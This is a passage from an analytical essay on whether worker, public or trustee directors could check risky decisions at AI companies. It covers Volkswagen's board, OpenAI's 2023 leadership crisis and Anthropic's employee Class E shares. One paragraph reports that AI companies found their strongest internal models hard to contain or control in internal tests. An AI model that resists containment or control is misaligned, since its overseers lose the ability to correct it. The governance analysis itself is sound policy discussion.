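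Countries with worker seats also have strong unions, industry-wide agreements on minimum pay, and strict rules on dismissal. Unions may already have won most of what worker directors would ask for. If so, seats might achieve more at a company without a union than they do in Germany. The evidence for this is poor. Jäger and colleagues compared German corporations in industries where collective agreements were common with those in industries where they were rare, and found that seats had no greater effect on wages where agreements were rare.

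Employee seats might instead need unions to work at all. In much of Europe, unions organize the elections, provide the candidates and train those elected. American companies have tried various forms of worker participation, but the survey reports that these died out when managers lost interest and no union pushed back. Only about 6% of American private-sector workers have a collective agreement, according to Jäger and Schoefer.

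An unorganized workforce's veto could therefore be weaker than it appears. Someone has to explain to several thousand busy employees what a safety evaluation means, find candidates willing to oppose the chief executive, and support a director who votes no. Without an organization to do this, employees might elect popular managers. An AI company that wanted its employees to act as a check would have to pay for independent advice and let them build that organization.

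### What small effects mean for each side

At companies where workers hold a third of the board seats or fewer, investment, productivity and profits have held up, despite opponents' predictions that investors would flee, production would stagnate and everyone would end up poorer. In one Swedish survey, 76% of corporate directors had a positive view of worker representation and 5% a negative one. An AI company that gave its staff a third of the board would probably not severely damage its business. The main reservation is that there is little evidence about innovation, which Jäger and Schoefer still list as an open question, and an AI company depends on innovation more than most of the German and Finnish companies in these studies.

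The same numbers suggest that a third of the seats is not enough to redirect a company. Worker directors did not raise pay much, though their voters would have liked them to, and they said they had little influence on strategy, which would include decisions about whether to release a powerful model. The more hopeful result, fewer layoffs in Finland, came from sharing information during a crisis in which both sides wanted to save jobs. A warning about a dangerous model might work in the same way if the executives were unaware of the danger. If they knew and wanted to go ahead, the worker directors would have no power to enforce the warning.

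Supporters can reply that employee seats changed little only because they carried so little power, and that a veto would be different. This is reasonable, but it means they can't use evidence that weak seats are harmless to show that strong ones would be. Studies of parity boards, where employees come closest to real power, find more change and also a possible cost to shareholders. The clearest changes, in takeovers and layoffs, protect the employees themselves.

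## Do employee and public directors protect people outside the company?

Worker directors have clearly made a difference in layoffs and takeovers, and in both they protected the people who elected them. Directors on a mixed board at an AI company would have the harder task of giving up revenue and jobs to prevent harm to people outside the company. Volkswagen's board, which included representatives of investors, employees and a state government, faced a choice of that kind when the company's cars were illegally polluting the air.

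### Volkswagen's diesel engines

From 2007 to 2015, Volkswagen cheated on American emissions tests by fitting its diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that recognized when a car was being tested and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road the controls did much less, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. At least eleven million cars had the software. Outsiders exposed the cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road and published the results in 2014, and the US Environmental Protection Agency announced the cheating in September 2015.

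*The Bug at Volkswagen* (Charles Elson, Craig Ferrere and Nicholas Goossen, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) describes the company's supervisory board. The workforce chose ten of the board's twenty members. The Porsche and Piëch families owned 31.5% of the equity but held 50.7% of the shareholder votes and controlled five seats. The state of Lower Saxony, where Volkswagen has its headquarters, owned 12.4% of the equity, held 20% of the votes and had two seats under a special law of 1960. Qatar's investment fund and an outside banker had the other three.

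The ten employee directors and the state's two therefore made up a majority. The same law requires two thirds of the board, or fourteen votes, to approve building or moving a factory, so no plant could move unless at least four employee directors agreed. Outside coal and steel, few workforces have had as much formal power over a large company.

Volkswagen's employee and public directors used their power in the spring of 2015 to help keep the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in his job. Ferdinand Piëch, the board's chair, was disappointed with Winterkorn's performance and tried to remove him. The head of the works council, Lower Saxony's premier Stephan Weil and Piëch's cousin Wolfgang Porsche all backed Winterkorn. Piëch lost and resigned. Berthold Huber, the vice-chair and a former leader of the metalworkers' union, ran the board until October, so an employee representative was chairing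 it when the emissions scandal broke.

Accounts still differ on what the directors knew. In 2017 German newspapers reported that Piëch had told prosecutors he warned four leading board members early in 2015 about signs of cheating in the United States. The four included Weil and the works council's head, Bernd Osterloh. All four denied it, and Volkswagen called the account false. In 2021 the supervisory board concluded that Winterkorn had breached his duty of care by failing, from late July 2015, to clear the matter up promptly. Winterkorn denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay the company about €11 million. No court has found that a worker or state director knew of the software before the summer of 2015.

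If Piëch's account is true, the most senior representatives of the employees and the public heard a warning and did not act on it; otherwise, they sat on the board for years without finding out. Either way, there is no sign that their seats protected anyone outside the company.

Elson and his co-authors go further and argue that the structure of the board helped to cause the scandal. A board oversees managers, who oversee staff, so staff representatives on the board help to direct their own supervision. Shareholders' directors often respond by doing the real work informally with management. They may also hold fewer meetings, send out papers at the last minute or let the board grow too large for serious discussion. The result is a bargain among interests in which "nobody was looking after the common enterprise". The bargain was easy to strike at Volkswagen because Piëch wanted to run the world's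 largest carmaker and the employees and the state wanted jobs, so all of them wanted growth. Directors who want the same thing have little reason to distrust each other, and some distrust is needed to check that a company obeys the law.

The last step fits the facts best. The 2015 vote shows how much the chief executive depended on the works council and the state, and the works council had praised him for the company's growth. The claim that worker seats hollowed out the board is harder to assess, because Elson and colleagues describe this as common in German companies but give little evidence that it happened at Volkswagen. They also blame three features together (a family whose share of the votes exceeded its share of the equity, a government shareholder and codetermination), and a single case cannot show how much each one contributed.

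Other observers divide the blame differently. An article from ECGI, a European network of corporate governance researchers, attributes the scandal to expansion at all costs, a hierarchical culture and a tight group of family and state owners, and holds that the German stakeholder model in general had little to do with it. A commentator for the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge sees virtues in codetermination but thinks that in this case the board put shareholders' and employees' interests ahead of the company's long-term needs. openDemocracy reported that labor was so strong at Volkswagen that observers called the arrangement "co-management". The company is therefore a poor guide to ordinary German boards, but a better guide to the boards proposed for AI companies, which would also give employees real power and add seats for the public.

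### The same failures without worker seats

Companies without worker directors have also faced claims of emissions cheating, which weakens the case that worker directors are the cause. In 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled US government claims that their engines used defeat devices. They included the American companies Caterpillar and Cummins, whose workers do not elect directors. In late 2023 Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion over claims that it had installed defeat devices in about 630,000 pickup truck engines, though it admitted no wrongdoing.

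Daimler is an intermediate case because it had a parity board but no controlling family and no German government as a major shareholder. In 2020 it agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims over its diesel cars, also without admitting liability. Companies both with and without worker directors have therefore faced these accusations.

Boeing's failure was inattention. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors, and in 2021 a Delaware judge let the case proceed, partly because the board allegedly had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss safety. Shareholders had elected all of these directors, and Elson's description of directors who never look closely at the hazard fits them at least as well as it fits Volkswagen's.

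Several scandals under each sort of board cannot show which sort has them more often. Researchers would need to know how many companies with each sort of board had the opportunity to cheat and how many did, including those that nobody caught. They have come closest to this comparison with accounting and taxes, where every company files figures each year.

### Accounting tricks and taxes

In *Monitoring or payroll maximization?*, Gleason, Kieback and colleagues (2021) studied listed German companies from 2009 to 2015. Employees get a third of the board seats once a company has more than 500 workers in Germany, so the researchers included only companies with fewer than 1,000, which let them compare those just above the threshold with similar ones just below it. They then looked for decisions on which a director who monitored managers carefully and a director who protected jobs would vote in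 opposite ways.

They first examined accruals, the entries that record income and costs before cash moves. Managers have to estimate some of these, such as how many customers will never pay, and can skew them to make profits look better or worse. Companies with worker directors had fewer extreme accruals in both directions. That counts against Elson's claim that worker seats weaken supervision in general, at least when workers hold a third of the seats.

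A company can also raise its reported profit by making more than it sells. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of €1 million and sells 10,000 machines a year. If it makes 10,000, each is assigned €100 of those costs, and the full €1 million is deducted from the year's sales. If it makes 20,000, each is assigned €50, so only €500,000 is deducted and the rest is recorded as part of the value of unsold stock. Reported profit rises by €500,000 although the company has sold nothing extra. The workers get more shifts, but shareholders may later have to pay for machines the company cannot sell.

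Gleason and colleagues found that companies with worker directors produced more across the whole range, including those that already overproduced, where a careful monitor would have stopped it. Managers can also raise profits by cutting administrative spending, which eliminates jobs. Among the companies that cut hardest, those with worker directors cut less. The production result rests on only 80 yearly observations of manufacturers with worker seats, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, higher production and smaller spending cuts are what one would expect if the directors cared mainly about payroll.

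Tax avoidance is a closer test of whether these directors protect outsiders, because other taxpayers bear the cost. Among the companies that avoided the most tax, those with worker directors had tax rates about six or seven percentage points closer to those of similar companies. But among the companies that avoided the least, those with worker directors avoided more. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so average tax avoidance did not change measurably and the public treasury had no clear gain. Gleason and colleagues count both effects as good monitoring, since a careful board neither risks trouble with the tax office nor overpays.

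The pattern changed in companies with large foreign sales, where tax planning could move jobs abroad. Worker directors restrained the most aggressive of these companies and did not encourage the cautious ones to avoid more tax. Taxpayers benefited, but as a by-product of the directors' defence of domestic jobs. For the same reason, the directors would have favored a tax scheme that created jobs in Germany.

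### Pollution

Worker directors have a better record in studies of the environment. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Mitbestimmung* (2026), a collection of research summaries from the German trade unions' foundation, includes a study by Robert Scholz of more than 200 listed companies. Companies with strong codetermination scored 18.9 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings than those without any, after he allowed for size and ownership. Scholz thinks employees take a longer view than investors and managers because most hope to stay at the company for years.

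This is a correlation, and the foundation's own institute funded the research. The scores are also a weak measure of harm to people outside the company. Companies score higher for good working conditions, which worker directors would seek anyway, and the scores depend heavily on what companies disclose. In September 2015, days before the emissions scandal broke, the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices named Volkswagen the most sustainable company in its industry.

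France allows a stronger research design because the law required companies to add worker directors at different times, so researchers can compare companies already covered with those that were not. Cavaco, Crifo and Reberioux (2025), in *Board-level employee representation and corporate sustainability*, found that employee directors made companies more likely to tie executives' pay to social and environmental targets. The effect was larger where an employee sat on the board's pay committee, and companies with such targets then performed better on those measures. An AI company could similarly make part of its chief executive's bonus depend on safety. But a safety bonus would need something to measure every year, as bonuses for low emissions do.

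Bartosch, Nicklich and Jackson, in *Employee Voice and Corporate Governance*, more directly studied the conflict between jobs and the environment, which arises because cutting carbon can close plants. They used interviews and company data from Germany and applied qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions shared by companies with a given outcome. They found that strong employee voice was a key factor in reducing a company's environmental impact. The method can show that employee voice is part of a combination that reduces this impact, but not how much pollution it prevents. This is still the best evidence that labor representatives sometimes act for people beyond the workforce even when jobs are in question.

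*Works Councils and Environmental Investment* (2002), a German study, suggests one reason employee directors might protect people outside the company. It found that companies with works councils invested more in the local environment, particularly when the council dealt with environmental matters. Employees usually live near the plant, so they and their children share the benefit of cleaner air. The exhaust from Volkswagen's cars mostly reached people in other towns and countries, so employees had less personal reason to reduce it.

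### What miners' unions can do

The clearest evidence that organized workers save lives comes from a study of unions, not board seats, in American coal mines. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz 2013) followed 2,645 underground mines from 1993 to 2010. Unionized mines had 14 to 32% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and burns, and 29 to 83% fewer deaths than comparable mines without a union.

Earlier studies, mostly of the 1970s, had found no benefit or even more injuries at unionized mines. Morantz thinks differences in reporting explain much of this. A non-union miner may not report a sore back for fear of the employer, but a death is hard to hide. In her data, union mines reported over 25% more of the injuries that are hard to verify, and their safety advantage was larger for injuries that are harder to conceal. She could not control for miners' pay or age, and too few mines gained or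 lost a union for her to compare the same mines before and after. But if workers at dangerous mines are more likely to unionize, as most researchers believe, her figures understate the benefit.

The union's safety committees at these mines made their own inspections, accompanied government inspectors and trained miners. In extreme cases, a collective agreement let them shut down a hazardous section of a mine. Finnish employees with seats in management bodies, by contrast, took no less long-term sick leave than others. The countries and outcomes differ, but together these findings suggest that the power to stop a specific dangerous activity does more for safety than a minority vote on all company decisions.

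This result is hard to extend to people outside the company. A miner who fears a roof fall can see the cracks, belongs to the union and can vote out a committee that ignores the danger. If the committee closes the section for a day, its members lose a little production to protect their own lives. Someone with asthma who lives downwind of the power station that burns the coal has no vote in the union. The committee's powers would work just as well to protect that person, but using them might mean selling less coal, so its members would have a reason not to.

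An AI company's staff could hold a similar power to halt a release. They would use it most reliably against dangers they expected to suffer themselves. Whether they used it to protect other people would depend on conscience, which can be strong. How often AI company staff have acted on conscience has to be judged from their own record.

### Directors who are supposed to represent the public

If employees cannot be relied on to represent people outside the company, those people could have their own directors. Germany's coal and steel law provides for an independent neutral member, but this person's role is to arbitrate between shareholders and employees, not to represent anyone else. The neutral member's vote is decisive only when the two sides disagree. If a steelworks' owners and employees both wanted to delay buying filters, their directors could outvote the neutral member ten to one on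 an eleven-member board.

Lower Saxony's two seats at Volkswagen are nearer to public representation, since voters choose the government that fills them. Elson and colleagues argue that such a government wants to be re-elected and that protecting jobs wins votes. Volkswagen is the region's largest private employer, while most of the people who inhaled its exhaust could not vote there. Elson and colleagues found no evidence that German politicians took part in the cheating, but they cite critics who complained that the federal government had shielded carmakers from stricter European emissions targets. Chancellor Angela Merkel defended that policy as protecting jobs, even after the scandal. Governments are supposed to regulate companies on behalf of everyone the companies might harm, but a government with seats and shares in a company has an added reason to protect it.

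Public pension funds in the United States allow a statistical test, because the share of politicians on their boards varies widely. Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh (2016), in *Political Representation and Governance*, compared how well the funds chose private equity investments, which are stakes in companies and property that do not trade on a stock exchange. Where the share of board members who were officials appointed by another official was ten percentage points higher, returns were 0.9 percentage points lower. The difference was 0.5 points for officials who sat on the board because of their office, and 0.2 to 0.4 points for members elected by the plan's participants.

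Those differences are large. The figures imply that the return would be 1.8 percentage points lower if a ten-member board went from two such appointees to four. Over ten years, $100 million would grow to about $259 million at 10% a year, but only $220 million at 8.2%.

Bad results are unlikely to have led to more politicians on the boards, because most states had fixed the make-up of these boards decades earlier, before private equity was important, and the pattern also holds between funds in the same state. Andonov and colleagues found that elected plan members did badly mostly because they knew less about finance. The officials had moderately good financial knowledge and still did worst. Their pension funds put more money into property, funds based in their own state and inexperienced managers. Results were also worse where the finance industry had given more to the campaigns of officials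 on the board. A treasurer of Connecticut, a former investment banker, took bribes to steer pension money, and one fund he chose lost 92% of the $27.5 million that the state put in.

Taxpayers usually have to make up a public pension fund's losses, so these officials were failing the people who had put them in office. In-state investments probably helped some local businesses, which were visible and grateful, while the cost was spread across millions of people who would never notice it. A director representing the public on an AI company's board could face similar pressures, because the company's employees and local suppliers would know how the director voted and most people at risk from its models would not.

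The analogy is limited because the study measured investment returns, not safety, and a politician who wants a fund to buy local property may have no similar motive when deciding whether to release a model. The study also shows little about directors nominated by a scientific academy or chosen by lottery. It did include members of the general public appointed by officials, and they did no better than appointed members of the pension plan. It also suggests that choosing public directors for their expertise would not be enough, since the directors with the largest shortfall in returns already had it. Public directors would also need terms and finances that make them independent of whoever appoints them.

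### Why rare disasters escape these studies

All this evidence comes from frequent events, such as tax payments, injuries and investments, but catastrophes are far rarer. Following 500 companies for ten years, as in the earlier example, would not reveal whether worker directors had halved a one-in-1,000 yearly risk of catastrophe. Researchers can use the usual sample-size formula to calculate how much more data they would need.

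Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of noticing one that is (the power). Statisticians turn these two requirements into the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the yearly probabilities of a catastrophe without and with worker directors (here one in 1,000 and one in 2,000), the number of company-years needed in each group is about

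(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

= 7.84 × 0.0015 ÷ 0.00000025 ≈ 47,000

A company-year is one company observed for one year. With 47,000 company-years in each group, researchers would expect 47 catastrophes among companies without worker directors and about 24 among companies with them.

Germany has had too few companies with parity boards to produce 47,000 company-years. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2024) counted 656 at the end of 2022, out of 1,084 companies that should have had such boards. At that number, reaching 47,000 would take about 72 years. The number was somewhat higher in the past, at 767 in 2002 according to the foundation and about 700 in the late 1990s according to Eurofound, an EU research agency. But even 700 companies in every year since the 1976 law would give only 35,000 company-years.

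The comparison group is a bigger problem. The 428 large companies that lack the required parity board would need about 110 years to supply their half of the data, and many of them deliberately avoided the law, so they may differ in other ways from companies that have one. Companies also share suppliers, technology and regulators, so their disasters are not independent, and even more data would be needed.

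A smaller risk requires proportionately more data. If worker directors cut the yearly chance from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, detecting the change would take about 470,000 company-years in each group. A larger effect would be easier to detect. Removing a one-in-1,000 danger entirely would take roughly 8,000 company-years to detect, or twelve years of data from Germany's parity companies. But nothing in the record of worker directors suggests an effect that large. Even if ten AI companies had employee directors, they would need 4,700 years to provide the 47,000 company-years required in the first example.

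The failure to find that worker directors, trustees or public directors prevent disasters is not evidence that they don't. One way around this problem is to study smaller failures that happen more often. Morantz could do this because American mines reported 29,229 traumatic injuries as well as 353 deaths in her study period, and the union's effect was in the same direction for both.

A drop in small failures doesn't always mean a lower risk of large ones, though. In March 2005 an explosion killed 15 workers at the Texas City refinery of BP, which had no worker directors. Injury rates at BP's American refineries had been improving, and a panel led by James Baker, the former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken this for a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Most of those injuries were slips, strains and falls, and preventing them had done little to prevent an explosion.

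## How employees of AI companies have used their influence

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reserves a board seat for its staff, yet in November 2023 OpenAI's employees forced out most of the company's board in five days. Staff at AI companies have also petitioned, resigned, leaked information and lost their jobs over safety. These episodes are the best available evidence of how such employees might vote as directors, although they differ considerably from the German and Finnish workers in the studies of worker directors.

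### Why AI staff might not vote like German workers

German workers live mostly on wages, while many AI staff hold large stakes in their employers. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a company valuation of $500 billion. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reported that some Anthropic staff had sold part of their holdings privately before the company went public. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk 2026), citing the company's final notice, reports that existing shareholders of all kinds sold about 24 million shares in the public offering. That is roughly $2 billion of stock in a company that the press valued at about $1.5 trillion. Employees who had not sold earlier therefore still had nearly all of their stake tied to the share price, which gives them a reason to accept a small chance of disaster in return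 for a likely gain.

AI staff can also change employers easily. A machinist in a dispute with Volkswagen has few comparable jobs nearby, but a well-known AI researcher can have another offer within days. This makes a threat to resign much more powerful and weakens the argument that employees are careful because they depend on one job.

When employees can easily leave, departures also change who is left to vote. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that safety had lost out to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. If 300 of a company's 1,000 employees think it is reckless and half of them leave for a rival, the critics' share of the workforce falls from 30%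 to about 18%.

Many AI staff chose their employer because of its stated mission, and some have given up money for it. But a mission as broad as making sure AI benefits humanity can support either side of an argument. In 2023 both OpenAI's directors and the employees who opposed them appealed to it.

The last difference is that some of these employees work directly with the hazard and may know things that no regulator does. Most of their colleagues never see the tests, so the result of a staff election would depend on whom those colleagues believed.

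### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and its directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that day. The only reason the directors gave in their announcement was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

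The directors named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Over the weekend Murati and other executives pressed them to bring Altman back. On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI.

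On Monday morning about 500 OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who came. By that evening more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Microsoft's chief technology officer then publicly offered to match their pay.

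The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the new directors were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. The deal did not restore Altman's or Brockman's board seat, but Altman regained his in March 2024.

The employees also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went through in early 2024, after he returned.

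The directors' fuller reasons came out later. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the board he owned the company's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, based largely on material from Murati.

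A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown of trust. It found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct had not required it. Shear had also said that the board did not remove Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The directors said safety was a factor because they could no longer rely on what Altman told them, about safety or anything else.

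### Did the staff defend their wealth or reject a bad explanation?

One interpretation is that OpenAI employees were protecting their shares. A share sale that would have made many of them rich was weeks away, and bringing Altman back was the surest way to save it. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that long-serving employees with large holdings had drafted the letter threatening to leave for Microsoft and had phoned colleagues late on the Sunday night to collect signatures. It also reported that few of them wanted to work for Microsoft. If so, the threat was partly a bluff to protect their holdings.

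On the second reading, the signers rejected a decision that nobody had explained to them. The directors had dismissed a popular chief executive without warning and gave no examples of what he had done, even when his senior colleagues asked for them. The signers wrote that the directors had shown themselves incapable of overseeing the company. An employee with no shares could reasonably have concluded the same from what was public that weekend.

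The size of the revolt makes it hard to decide between these readings. If money had been the motive, employees with large holdings should have signed more often than recent hires with almost none. But over 90% of the workforce signed, which leaves too few refusals to compare the groups. Some people may also have signed for neither reason. Toner argued that staff believed they had to choose between Altman's return and the company's collapse, and that some feared retaliation if they opposed him. A list of names that colleagues could read as it grew would also have put pressure on anyone who hesitated.

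Both motives probably mattered, and both led employees to the same choice. This limits what the episode can show about catastrophic risk, because no dangerous release was in dispute. The directors never asked employees to give up money to protect strangers, so nobody knows how many would have agreed. The episode does show how much power employees had without a board seat, and that they used it to keep a chief executive in office. Employee representatives at Volkswagen had likewise helped keep Martin Winterkorn in office in 2015.

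A staff director might have changed events without changing which side employees took. The director could have warned the other four how the company would react and insisted that they prepare an explanation. If the director had known in advance and kept the secret, as German law would require, fellow employees might have wanted that director removed too.

### Employees who objected to their own company

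Employees have also used their influence to protect outsiders. In 2018 several thousand people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. The signers had nothing to gain personally. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. However, the contract was small relative to Google's revenue, and the company dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

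In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a promise never to disparage the company or risk losing stock they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the company's governance team, left without signing, though he believed he was giving up about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released former employees from the promise.

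The following month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that staff were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they cover illegal acts, while many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four things:

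- to make no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding money
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organization
- to support a culture in which staff can discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks after the other channels have failed

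Far fewer people signed than the 700 of the previous November, but signing meant something different each time. Employees who signed in 2023 joined nearly all of their colleagues and most of the senior management. In 2024 the signers were challenging company policy, and the four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Public letters therefore probably understate how many people share a criticism and overstate support for a popular boss. A secret ballot for a staff director would correct both errors, which is an argument for elections regardless of how employees would vote.

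California has since adopted part of what the signers wanted. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, protects employees who assess the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company. The act does not protect reports to independent evaluators, who often understand a model better than a public prosecutor would.

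A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 centered on contact with such an evaluator. On 9 October, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

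The three researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an independent organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He replied that talking to METR was the job. In a joint letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

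Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because the material the researchers shared is confidential. A company has to be able to enforce rules on sensitive information, and safety researchers can break them. But whichever account is right, a colleague who doesn't know whether the three broke a clear rule or merely annoyed someone has reason to tell evaluators less. The protection that German law gives worker directors would not have solved this problem, because a director who passed board papers to an evaluator would breach the duty of secrecy.

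The widest report of staff opinion so far came six weeks later. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

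This is the best evidence that AI staff see a danger of the kind a safety vote is meant to address, and that owning shares has not stopped them from seeing it. Anthropic had gone public only five days before. But the report gives no figures, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a journalist than contented ones. And employees risk nothing by giving an opinion in confidence, but could lose a good deal of money by voting against a release.

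According to Axios, staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A veto over releases would not cover that choice. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. If the danger begins when a company trains a model or runs it internally, employees would need a say over those steps too.

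### What Anthropic's employee shares allow

Anthropic's registration statement described a new Class E stock that the company would issue to employees other than the co-founders, giving them a separate vote "only on certain limited matters". The shares carry no economic rights. Anthropic planned to authorize the stock when its public offering was complete, and it announced on 20 November that the offering had closed (Anthropic, 2026).

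The cover of the registration statement does not name the limited matters, leaving them to a later section on each class of stock, and other accounts describe them differently. Before the filing, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) carried a Reuters summary of a report in The Information that employee shares would serve as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI, working from the filing, describes a vote on "specified protections". A tie-breaker vote would let employees settle disputes between two other parties, and a vote on protections would let them block changes that would harm them or something they are supposed to guard. Employees could have either power or both.

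None of these descriptions suggests a vote on whether to release a model. Stockholders of a Delaware company normally vote on directors, mergers and changes to the charter, and leave product decisions to the board and executives. A vote on releases would be unusual enough that accounts of the filing would surely have mentioned it.

The more important question is whether employees could help remove Anthropic's existing safeguards. Mowshowitz concludes that they and the founders can together overrule the trust, which would be a change from the company's earlier rules. loops found no provision in the charter, as it stood on 7 October, that let other shareholders override the trust. Turning the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. loops inferred that any way of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement,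 which is not public, and expected Anthropic to amend the charter again before the offering closed. Mowshowitz was reading the later plan, so both could be right.

The cover of the registration statement is compatible with his reading but does not confirm it. It states that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, an analysis of the final prospectus, Zinner (2026) notes one limit on the trust, an additional approval requirement for one of its four seats. A tie-breaking vote for employees would also make sense if Anthropic expected the founders and the trust to disagree one day. That reading is therefore plausible, but how much it matters depends on what triggers the employees' vote and how large a majority they need.

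If he is right, the employees' vote would protect the trust, because the seven founders, who hold a majority of the general vote, could not overrule it without persuading the staff. But the vote would also give the founders a legal way to win any dispute in which the staff took their side.

If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei for insisting on releasing a model they thought dangerous, and the other founders wanted him back, the employees would decide the outcome. At OpenAI in 2023, more than nine in ten employees sided with the chief executive over directors whose duty was to the mission, and they had to threaten mass resignation to get their way. Anthropic's employees might need only a vote. The result could differ if the directors explained their decision well and staff had seen the danger in their own tests. The employees whom Axios described might well refuse to help.

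### How Class E compares with a codetermination seat

German worker directors vote on whatever comes before the supervisory board, while holders of Anthropic's Class E shares can vote only on a short list of matters. Class E holders as a group elect none of Anthropic's directors, and the founders can outvote staff who own ordinary Class A shares.

On the matters it covers, the employees' vote could be stronger than an employee seat on a German board. If a change at Anthropic requires Class E approval, a casting vote cannot replace that approval. The employees would then have a narrow veto that is hard to get around, similar to the one over labour directors in German coal and steel companies.

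The two arrangements also differ in what employees know when they vote. A worker director learns about a problem over a five-year term and can raise it before the board has decided. An employee with a Class E share votes after a dispute has reached the stockholders, probably in a hurry and with each side campaigning. OpenAI's staff faced those conditions in November 2023.

Anthropic could give its staff something closer to a codetermination seat without changing the trust. The founders control the three board seats that the trust does not fill, so they could hold an employee election and give the winner one of those seats.

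## How trustees and similar guardians have fared, and who can hold them to account

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far relied on people who choose their own successors and whose job is to protect a mission. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard call such people "self-appointed mission guardians". The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is the only other company they know of with outside investors whose guardians could override those investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit. The usual worry is that guardians will give way to investors. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much and bring about the opposite of what they wanted.

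### The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it known for progressive politics. By 1999 its share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual board of eleven. Unilever filled two seats, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine went to independent directors who elected their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

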